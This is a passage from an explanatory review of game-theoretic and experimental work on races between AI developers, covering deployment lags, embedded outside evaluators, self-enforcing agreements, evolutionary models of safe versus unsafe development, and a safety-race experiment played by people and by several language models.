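All of this assumes that each developer sees its rival's capability at every moment. In practice, a company may use a more capable AI model internally than any it has released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag L. A new model stays hidden for L units of time, and it earns money or creates danger only after its release.

Suppose one developer secretly starts racing while the second keeps pace with safety. The second learns of this only after L units of time, when the first releases its first unsafe model, and then races forever. By then the first developer has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the second can never close because both now advance at full speed.

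With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, the paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as joint racing. As the lag grows, its value approaches 0.417, the payoff from racing against a rival that never notices. Pacing is worth 0.4. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, which gives a critical lag L of about 0.61. Pacing is a Nash equilibrium only up to this lag.

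A very long lag turns the race into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer had to choose once between pacing and racing. If both paced, each would get 0.4, and if both raced, each would get 0.345. If only one raced, it would get 0.417 and its rival 0.256. Each would therefore do better by racing whatever its rival did, so pacing is possible only when developers expect a quick response to racing.

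The critical lag depends on the danger and on how much business the leader takes from its rival. In the last column of the table, α and β are each 2 higher, so joint progress is worth the same as before but a lead is worth more.

| Constant hazard rate | Critical lag with α = 2, β = 1 | Critical lag with α = 4, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
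| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

If one unit of time is ten years, the longest lag that still supports pacing in the bottom row is about six years in the milder market and about 14 months in the more competitive one. In the top row, it is about ten months and about three months. No lag is short enough to support pacing when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because a developer doesn't benefit from cheating even if its rival never finds out.

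Joint racing also remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so better information about rivals can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Letting outsiders watch

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. In the one-off Armstrong model, publishing capabilities often made the race more dangerous. When developers can respond to one another, publication also makes cheating less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside each company, such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models.

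Outsiders have already seen some hidden models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. The assessment ended on 16 March and METR published the report on 19 May, so even this assessment had a two-month lag.

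Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this was less useful because some of the worst risks may arise from internal use long before then. Apollo itself evaluates AI models. Its argument supports the case for observers but conflicts with the assumption that a model is harmless until deployment, on which the critical lag in the example depends. If hidden models were as dangerous as released ones, a secret racer would endanger its present business before earning anything from its new models. With a hazard rate of 0.9, secretly racing forever would then be worth less than pacing at any lag.

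An observer helps sustain pacing only if the rival learns how fast the developer is advancing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. The company said it cannot publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as compute and training information, which a rival would want in order to judge Anthropic's speed. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six members and cannot see the model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. Reuters also reports doubts about the evaluators' independence, since the companies choose them. An evaluator could avoid some of the conflict over trade secrets by publishing only whether a developer had kept to an agreed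 pace.

OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and METR's first assessment will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Such projects may uncover dangerous behaviour, but a rival worried about secret racing would need information for as long as the slowdown was supposed to last.

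A developer can also publish a measure of its own progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released internal figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 at a recent milestone, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. No comparable figures were available from other developers. Differences in training data and in how models divide up text would make such figures hard to compare, and perplexity may miss gains from later stages of training.

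If only one developer publishes its progress, that developer cannot gain by racing in secret, so its rival has less to fear from it. But the rival can still race in secret, and permanent pacing requires that neither developer be tempted to do so.

### Two developers and a known danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers count a disaster only as lost profit. At a constant hazard rate of 0.3, for example, joint racing is worth 0.435 to each developer and joint pacing is worth 0.4, so they race. This would change if each developer gave harm to others at least 61 percent as much weight as its own loss. A disaster that killed many people would harm society far more than that, so profit-seeking developers may race at levels of danger where everyone else would want them to pace.

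The developers also know the hazard rate. If it is certain to be 0.6, joint racing is worth 0.385, less than the 0.4 from pacing, and pacing is an equilibrium. If it is instead equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, the average is still 0.6, but racing is worth 0.5 in the first case and 0.3125 in the second. Its average value is then 0.406, which is more than the value of pacing. Uncertainty makes racing more attractive because a developer gains more if the danger turns out to be zero than it loses if the danger is twice as high. Developers that cannot tell where the threshold lies also don't know what speed is safe.

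The model takes g, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, as given. Suppose instead that developers could pay to raise it from 0.5 to 0.6. Joint pacing would then be worth 0.417 to each developer instead of 0.4, a combined gain of 0.033. If the research cost 0.025, it would benefit the pair, but neither developer would pay for it alone to gain 0.017. At a hazard rate of 0.9, the same research would also eliminate the racing equilibrium. Developers could therefore remain in a race that a little more safety research would end, because each leaves that research to the other.

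With only two developers, each also knows whose actions to monitor and respond to. If a third developer kept racing whatever the other two did, it would eventually have the most advanced technology, and the other two would gain no safety by slowing down.

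## Many developers with nobody to enforce an agreement

Two developers can keep to a shared pace because each responds when the other speeds up. In a larger group, the threat of that response has to deter every member at once.

### Repeated play

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a lone racer gets 8, joint pausing gives each developer 5 and joint racing gives each 4. Game theorists call these payoffs T, R and P, for temptation, reward and punishment. Suppose the developers play this game round after round, and each multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Both use the previous section's grim trigger, so a single departure from the pause leads to permanent racing.

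A developer that keeps pausing gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). One that races gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 0.75 here. Racing gains 3 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the later rounds together must count at least three times as much as the present one.

A round lasts as long as a developer can race before the others respond. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, δ is 0.90 if they take a year to respond and 0.75 if they take 2.9 years. The formula also assumes that play continues after a disaster. If a disaster ended all profit, a δ of about 0.55 would be enough to deter cheating, because retaliation would then put all of the cheater's future profit at risk.

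More members make the condition harder to meet. Suppose a lone racer takes 3 from each paused rival, before adjusting for the risk of disaster. After that adjustment, its expected payoff is 8 in a group of two, 15.2 in a group of five and 27.2 in a group of ten, and the required δ rises from 0.75 to 0.91 and 0.96. Every member also has to be patient enough. If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of being patient enough, the chance that all ten are is only 35 percent.

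False alarms also make cooperation harder to sustain. If developers always notice real cheating but also see cheating that didn't happen in a share ε of rounds, δ(1 − ε) must be at least 0.75. If each developer looks guilty by mistake in 5 percent of rounds, two developers need a δ of 0.83 and five need 0.97. With six or more, no amount of patience is enough, even if the payoffs don't change with the size of the group. A shorter punishment would let the group recover from a mistake, but it deters cheating less. A cheater loses less from three rounds of racing than the 3 it gained, and four rounds deter it only if δ is at least 0.89.

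A known final round removes the threat. Everyone races in that round because nothing follows it, so nobody can be rewarded for pausing in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out a pause in every earlier round. If the end is uncertain, even a perfectly patient developer will pause only if there is at least a 75 percent chance of another round. A race with a finish line may stop meeting this condition as the finish approaches, and if everyone can foresee when, the pause fails in the earlier rounds too. A stag hunt doesn't have this problem, because a developer that expects the others to pause does best by pausing, even in the last round.

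### Agreements that enforce themselves

The grim trigger is also weak because, after someone has cheated, all the developers would do better to forgive and go back to 5 each than to race for 4. If they expect to forgive, the threat of a race won't deter anyone from cheating.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study treaties that no third party can enforce. One is a repeated game that allows only threats the countries would not want to renegotiate. The other jointly determines who signs, what the treaty requires and what the non-signatories do. In both models, when many countries share the resource, treaties can achieve little beyond what the countries would do anyway.

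An agreement of this kind is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). For example, suppose there are ten developers, and each one that pauses loses 5 but adds 2 in safety for every developer, including itself. A developer won't pause alone, since it would lose 3 overall. Two that paused together would each lose 1, but three would each gain 1. If one of the three left, the other two would go back to racing, and the one that left would lose its gain of 1. A fourth member would do better by leaving, because the other three would keep pausing. It would avoid the loss of 5 and give up only 2 in safety. The stable agreement therefore has exactly three members.

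| Value of one pause to each developer | Members of the stable agreement | Total gain from it | Total gain if all ten pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 150 |
| 1.1 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The agreement is large only when there is little to gain. If each pause is very valuable, a few members will keep pausing without the rest, so the others have no reason to join. Economists who modelled environmental treaties in the 1990s often found the same pattern. The three-member agreement has some value here only because each pause adds some safety. If the danger depended on the frontier alone, pauses by three of the ten developers might achieve nothing.

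A minimum-participation clause makes an agreement take effect only if enough developers join. If the clause requires all ten, each developer in the top row gets 15 by joining and 0 by refusing, so it joins. But if one refuses, the other nine would still gain 13 each by pausing without it. A developer that expects them to waive the clause will therefore refuse, not pause, and get 18.

Members can also penalize outsiders, for instance by refusing to trade with them. Leaving the full agreement raises a developer's payoff by 3, so any larger penalty keeps it in. If each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5, a developer does better by joining once there are at least seven members. Agreements of three and of ten are then both stable, and the developers need some way to get from three members to ten. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts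 trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and every country has joined. Affordable substitutes also helped. Trade restrictions have their own credibility problem, because members lose business too.

Developers can also be rewarded for joining an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no court to enforce it as long as the leader still has discoveries to withhold. When being ahead is very valuable, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

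### One optimist is enough

Developers may fail to hold back even if none of them wants an advantage over the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who care only about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each has a chance p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

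1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.1, the chance is 10 percent for one developer, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten. This effect, called the unilateralist's curse, can occur even if developers' errors are too pessimistic as often as too optimistic. The most optimistic developer decides what happens, and a larger group is likely to include someone more optimistic. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. The 65 percent figure assumes independent errors. If all ten developers relied on the same flawed evidence and made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 10 percent.

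Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction. He first vowed to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that the risk of a German bomb outweighed the danger of sharing the idea and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

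The curse also affects agreements that any one party can block. If each of ten developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good joint pause, an agreement that needs all ten fails 65 percent of the time. Requiring everyone to join discourages free riding, but it also lets one developer's honest mistake block the agreement.

Developers can reduce the problem by pooling their evidence or by voting. If at least six of the ten had to approve a harmful step, independent errors would lead to its approval in only about one in 7,000 cases. Developers that cannot communicate can each demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true value of a step and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. Each developer should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two developers, or above 1 when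 there are four.

Pooling evidence is harder among rivals, since a warning may look like an attempt to slow a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories with private evidence of danger. Each may set its threshold for action too high because it fears falling behind, and then even compelling warnings do not lead to a joint response.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of deferring to the group might not have improved history, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. This is the main objection in a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

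Whether it is better to let any developer act alone depends on how much damage a harmful step can do. Suppose nine in ten steps are good and each developer independently misjudges either kind 10 percent of the time. If any of ten developers can act, nearly every good step goes ahead, compared with 90 percent if one developer decides. But 65 percent of harmful steps also go ahead, instead of 10 percent. Letting any developer act is better on average only if the damage from a harmful step is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a good one. Ordinary research may well meet that condition, but a step that risks a disaster for everyone does not.

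### Developers that copy what pays

In the models so far, developers calculate what to do. In evolutionary game theory, developers start with different habits and tend to copy whoever earns more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a race between two developers drawn from a population of 100.

A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c each round. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, at speed s. Each round, the two developers share a market income b in proportion to their speeds. With probability f, outsiders discover that an unsafe developer is cutting corners, and it earns nothing that round. The row developer's payoff from one round is as follows.

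| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c | (1 − f)b/(s + 1) + fb − c |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − f)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − f²)b/2 |

The race takes W rounds at speed 1, and whoever finishes first gets a prize B. Developers that finish together share it. A developer that is always unsafe also has a chance p of a setback that makes it lose everything. In the main version of the model, this risk is private. The next table gives the average payoff per round when b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5, f is 0.1, p is 0.6 and B is 10,000. The short race takes 100 rounds and the long one a million.

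| | Formula | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | B/2W + round payoff | 51 | 1.01 |
| Safe against unsafe | round payoff | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe against safe | (1 − p)(sB/W + round payoff) | 60.9 | 0.87 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/2W + round payoff) | 30.8 | 0.80 |

The short race is a prisoner's dilemma, because the prize is worth 100 a round and an unsafe developer takes all of it from a safe one. In the long race, the prize adds only 0.01 a round, and a developer does better by being safe whatever its rival does.

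From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff with that of another chosen at random. The more the other earns, the more likely the first is to copy it. A strategy is more likely to take over if it earns more than its rival when half the population uses each. In a short race, this favours safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), but developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p is above 1 − 1/s. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 0.78 and 0.33. When p is between the two thresholds, copying spreads unsafe development even though everyone would earn more if all were safe.

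More teams widen this range. The table also gives the risk above which universal safety is a Nash equilibrium of a single race.

| Teams in a short race | Joint safety pays more above | Joint safety is an equilibrium above | Copying favours safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

When ten teams are all safe, each expects a tenth of the prize, but a single unsafe team would take all of it. Only a very high private risk can offset that gain. Han and colleagues find that the thresholds for short races stay the same even if a setback also hurts the safe developers, because they have already lost the prize to an unsafe rival and have little left to lose.

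They also include a conditional strategy, which develops safely in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. It makes no difference in a short race, because by the time the conditional developer responds, its rival is ahead and goes on to win. Retaliation worked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because a cheater still had most of its income to lose. Here most of the income comes from a single prize, which the rival wins despite the retaliation.

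### Too much caution

If the risk is low, unsafe development can be better for all the developers. In a short race with a risk of 0.1, each developer receives 67.5 a round if all are unsafe and 50 if all are safe, excluding market income. Unsafe developers reach the prize in two thirds of the time that safe ones take, which more than makes up for the occasional setback. A rule that forced everyone to be safe would therefore reduce their payoff by 26 percent.

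In a long race, developers may be too cautious even without any rule. Without monitoring (f = 0), they do better if they all develop unsafely until the risk reaches 0.5, but the conditional strategy displaces unsafe development once the risk passes 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking between those two levels. Closer monitoring can widen the range of risk in which developers are too cautious. If f is 0.5, safe development takes over at every level of risk, although developers would do better if they all developed unsafely when the risk is below 0.33.

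The case for encouraging risk in an unmonitored long race depends on an odd assumption in the payoffs that a conditional developer facing an unsafe rival bears none of the risk of a setback, even though it cuts corners in every round but the first. If it bore the full risk, both thresholds would be 0.5 and there would be no excess caution to correct. The supplement by Han and colleagues gives the same threshold when a setback also destroys the rival's payoff.

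The payoffs count only the developers' gains and losses. In the short race with a risk of 0.1, joint safety would be better overall if each setback also harmed outsiders by more than about 1.2 times the value of the prize. The warning about over-regulation therefore applies most strongly to technologies whose failures mainly hurt the company that makes them.

### Penalties, rewards and hubs

Developers can also try to influence one another directly. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model safe developers that slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate with it. Imposing this penalty also slows the safe developer.

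In a short race between two developers with s = 1.5, unsafe development has the advantage without penalties until the risk reaches 0.78. If a penalty reduces both developers' speeds by 0.75, that threshold falls to 0.67. If it reduces both by 1.5, the unsafe developer stops completely and the threshold falls to 0.33, the level above which safe development is better for everyone. A penalty can therefore work even if it slows the developer imposing it as much as its target. But penalties that slow the target a lot and the developer imposing them only a little also suppress unsafe development at low risk, where it would give everyone a higher payoff.

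The alternative is to reward other safe developers by sharing knowledge or staff to speed them up. This helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the recipient gains 1 and the giver loses 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.67. Developers that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it, so givers stay rare, but they help safe development displace unsafe development. Rewards don't suppress useful haste when the risk is low, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when the risk is unknown. They recommend strong penalties when the risk is clearly high.

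In these models, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers in networks, where they race against their neighbours and copy them. The results hardly change on a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours. But unsafe development becomes much less common in short races when the network is scale-free, meaning that a few developers have many links and most have few.

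Hubs earn money from many races at once, so their neighbours tend to copy them. A safe hub therefore ends up with safe neighbours and earns more than an unsafe hub, whose neighbours become unsafe rivals. Making a few hubs permanently safe strengthens this effect. In long races, a single committed hub among a thousand developers is usually enough to make everyone safe, even when haste would earn more. The advantage of scale-free networks largely disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links. Large developers can therefore lead others to safety only if the others copy whoever earns the most in total, rather than the most per race.

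### Small groups and costly signals

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) uses a similar copying process to study voluntary codes of ethics. Each member of a group decides whether to give up something to follow the code. If too few follow it, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have. Cooperation spreads more easily when it requires little sacrifice, when the perceived loss is large and when groups are small.

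Group size matters because it changes how often one member's decision determines the outcome. Suppose half of a group must cooperate to avoid an expected loss of 0.5, and only one in ten developers in the population currently cooperates. In a group of two, a member's decision determines the outcome 90 percent of the time, so cooperating is worth giving up as much as 0.45. In a group of ten, it does so less than 1 percent of the time, so cooperating is worth giving up only 0.004. Cooperation can therefore start in small groups and spread as others see them succeed. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend working with individual laboratories or professional bodies, letting participants choose to join, and starting with a few modest demands.

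This advice assumes that a group's failure hurts only its own members. When everyone shares the danger, dividing the developers into small groups doesn't make any group's decision more important to the outcome. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that splitting climate talks among all countries into smaller groups would not help, but that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would, even if they formed two or three competing treaties. If the danger depends on how advanced the leading technology is, the equivalent would be talks among only the most advanced developers.

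LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that developers keep their promises to cooperate. They mention costly signals as a way to make promises more honest but don't include them in the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. In the repeated game with payoffs of 8, 5 and 4, racing gains a developer 3 against a paused rival and 2.4 against a racing one. A developer that would lose more than 3 by breaking its promise would therefore pause whatever its rival did. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that signals of cooperative intent could stabilise risky cooperation among AI companies in this way. Without an outside enforcer, the loss has to come from another source, such as customers or employees leaving.

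### When the developers are a few deliberate firms

Copying reasonably describes how testing routines or ethical codes spread among hundreds of developers that release one product after another. It describes a single race among five companies less well, because the race is over by the time there is a winner to copy, and after a disaster there may be nobody left to learn from it.

Developers in these models also have better information when they copy each other than real companies would. They compare average payoffs, which include the risk of setbacks, whereas real companies see only the results so far. If the risk of a setback is 10 percent, nine in ten unsafe developers will look successful, and rivals may copy them without noticing the risk they took.

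In the two-team race, firms that choose deliberately can do better than firms that copy others when the risk is between 0.67 and 0.78. Copying spreads unsafe development in this range, but the game is a stag hunt, so two deliberate firms that each expect the other to be safe have no reason to cut corners. In other cases, deliberate firms do worse. For example, if a safe developer imposes a penalty that takes 1.5 off both developers' speeds, its own project moves backwards. In the evolutionary model, it imposes the penalty automatically, but a real firm might decide that the setback was too great, and its rival might count on that. Below a risk of 0.67, models of deliberate choice and of copying both predict that each developer in a single short race will cut corners unless something changes the payoffs, even though both would earn more if both were safe whenever the risk is above 0.33.

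## Races played in the laboratory by people and by language models

In the models described so far, developers either work out their best move or copy whoever earns the most. In experiments, researchers put people into a race and record what they do. Researchers have recently run the same kind of test on language models.

### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a race for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more per round, whatever the rival chose. A player earned 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both were unsafe, 1 if both were safe and 0.6 for being safe alone.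 The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who finished level split it.

The winner, or each player after a tie, ran a private risk of a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. A player that lost the race kept its earnings from the rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The three groups of participants differed only in this maximum.

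Suppose that a player has to be safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The table gives its expected earnings.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to develop safely if the maximum risk, p, is at least 0.515, the level at which a lone unsafe player's payoff of 121.6(1 − p) falls to the 59 each player gets when both are safe. It is an equilibrium for both to develop unsafely if p is at most 0.921, the level at which their payoff of 68(1 − p) falls to the 5.4 a lone safe player gets. Between these two levels the game is a stag hunt, and both the 60 and the 90 percent groups were in that range. A player in the 60 percent group does better by being safe only if it thinks its rival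 is at least 68 percent likely to be safe, while in the 90 percent group the threshold is 3 percent.

Real players can respond to each other, so they can exploit a rival that is always safe. A player can choose Unsafe once, stay safe afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this carries a 10 percent chance of a setback and yields about 99 on average instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Among the four strategies, always being unsafe and starting unsafe then copying are both equilibria when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy.

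### What the participants did

The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses, meaning that they published them before collecting any data. They expected players to act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict behaviour in the race.

The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent. The true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction, but not as large as the payoffs would justify. Players' choice of gamble, from a certain 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

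Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time and, in a simple comparison over all rounds, were significantly less safe than the other two groups (p = 0.027 and 0.016). But 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer significant when the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and allows for paired players' influence on each other.

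People therefore responded to danger much less than the theory predicts. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evolutionary version of the game, in which players copy successful strategies. With strong copying, it predicts that players will make the unsafe choice 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted the data best with very weak copying. At the fitted value, a player comparing itself with someone who earned 50 more would switch to that strategy 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if it chose at random. The fitted model reproduces the small differences between the groups mostly by assuming that players hardly respond to payoffs.

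### Did falling behind drive unsafe choices?

The title's claim comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after their main hypotheses had failed. These cover 2,888 decisions made from the second round on by 338 participants in 172 pairs. They use logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice.

A player's choice was most clearly associated with its rival's last move. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient for that move is 0.607 (p = 0.002), so the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 times as high after the rival had been unsafe. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a safe move by its rival would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an unsafe one. This estimate applies when the player's own last move was safe and the gap between the two players was average. Players who were unsafe in the first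 round also tended to be unsafe later, with a coefficient of 0.291 (p < 0.05) before controlling for the race's history and 0.217 (p < 0.1) afterwards.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to be unsafe (the coefficient for a lead of one step is −0.296, p = 0.048). The estimates for other combinations of last moves come from adding the paper's interaction terms to this coefficient.

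| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of a one-step lead on the log-odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.2 |

After making an unsafe move, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely than players who were behind to make another. A simpler analysis that doesn't separate the four cases gives a small positive coefficient for a lead (0.065), but it is not statistically significant. The negative coefficient in the top row is no longer significant (−0.238, p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the first-round choice. In the type of model the researchers had preregistered, the effects of the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and the player's position (p = 0.064) are not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level.

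None of these numbers isolates a cause. A player's position results partly from its earlier choices, since unsafe players move ahead faster, and each player's moves reflect everything both have done so far. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and describe the coefficients as associations, although their title uses the causal word "drives". The experiment gives good reason to think that players answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves, as they do in many repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The idea that falling behind makes people reckless is still a hypothesis, which a new experiment could test, perhaps by giving a randomly chosen player a head start.

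Such an experiment would also have to separate the fear of losing from the higher payoff from playing Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up risked nothing by playing Unsafe and earned 1.4 more per round, which was a reason to choose it even for a player who didn't mind losing. Individual human choices were also hard to predict from the state of the race. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each choice from the last moves, the gap, the risk and the round number, and its balanced accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

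### Followers in patent races

Earlier experiments on patent races point the other way. In these races, players pay for progress and face no risk of disaster, so the question is how much each one invests. Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of the same name, in which the leader invests more than the follower and both invest more as the gap closes. Zizzo found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Players who were level did invest more near the finish, as the theory predicts, but this may have reflected a general tendency to invest more as the race went on. He concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

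Kassab and Xie's results came closer to their theory's predictions. In their experiment, 94 people played 470 races and chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. The researchers set the starting positions, so this design does show the effect of a head start. Players who began ahead won about 95 percent of the time. In the longer races, effort averaged 1.65 when players were level, 1.47 when they were ahead and 0.84 when they were behind. Followers eased off, but many kept trying once they were two points behind, when the theory predicts they would give up.

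The payoffs can explain why followers held back in one experiment and may have rushed in the other. Effort in a patent race costs money even if the player loses, so a follower saves money by giving up. In the race where players chose between Safe and Unsafe, moving faster earned money immediately and only winners risked a loss. A real developer that falls behind faces a mix of these incentives, because extra computing power costs money whether or not the developer wins, while skipping a safety test saves money.

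Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This fits the previous section's argument that a pause becomes harder to sustain as the end of a race approaches. In a 2010 experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues, which Kassab and Xie also describe, players reacted less to changes in the payoffs than equilibrium theory predicts, much like the participants who faced risks of 60 and 90 percent.

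### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-company race, and compared 60 player records for each model with 340 complete human records. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for Google's three Gemini models.

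The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices for people (from the second round on) and for five of the models.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
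| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. People did not switch in this way. Two players maximising their joint earnings would make the same choices as Claude Opus 5, because they earn slightly more from joint unsafe development than from joint safety at 10 percent and far less at 90 percent.

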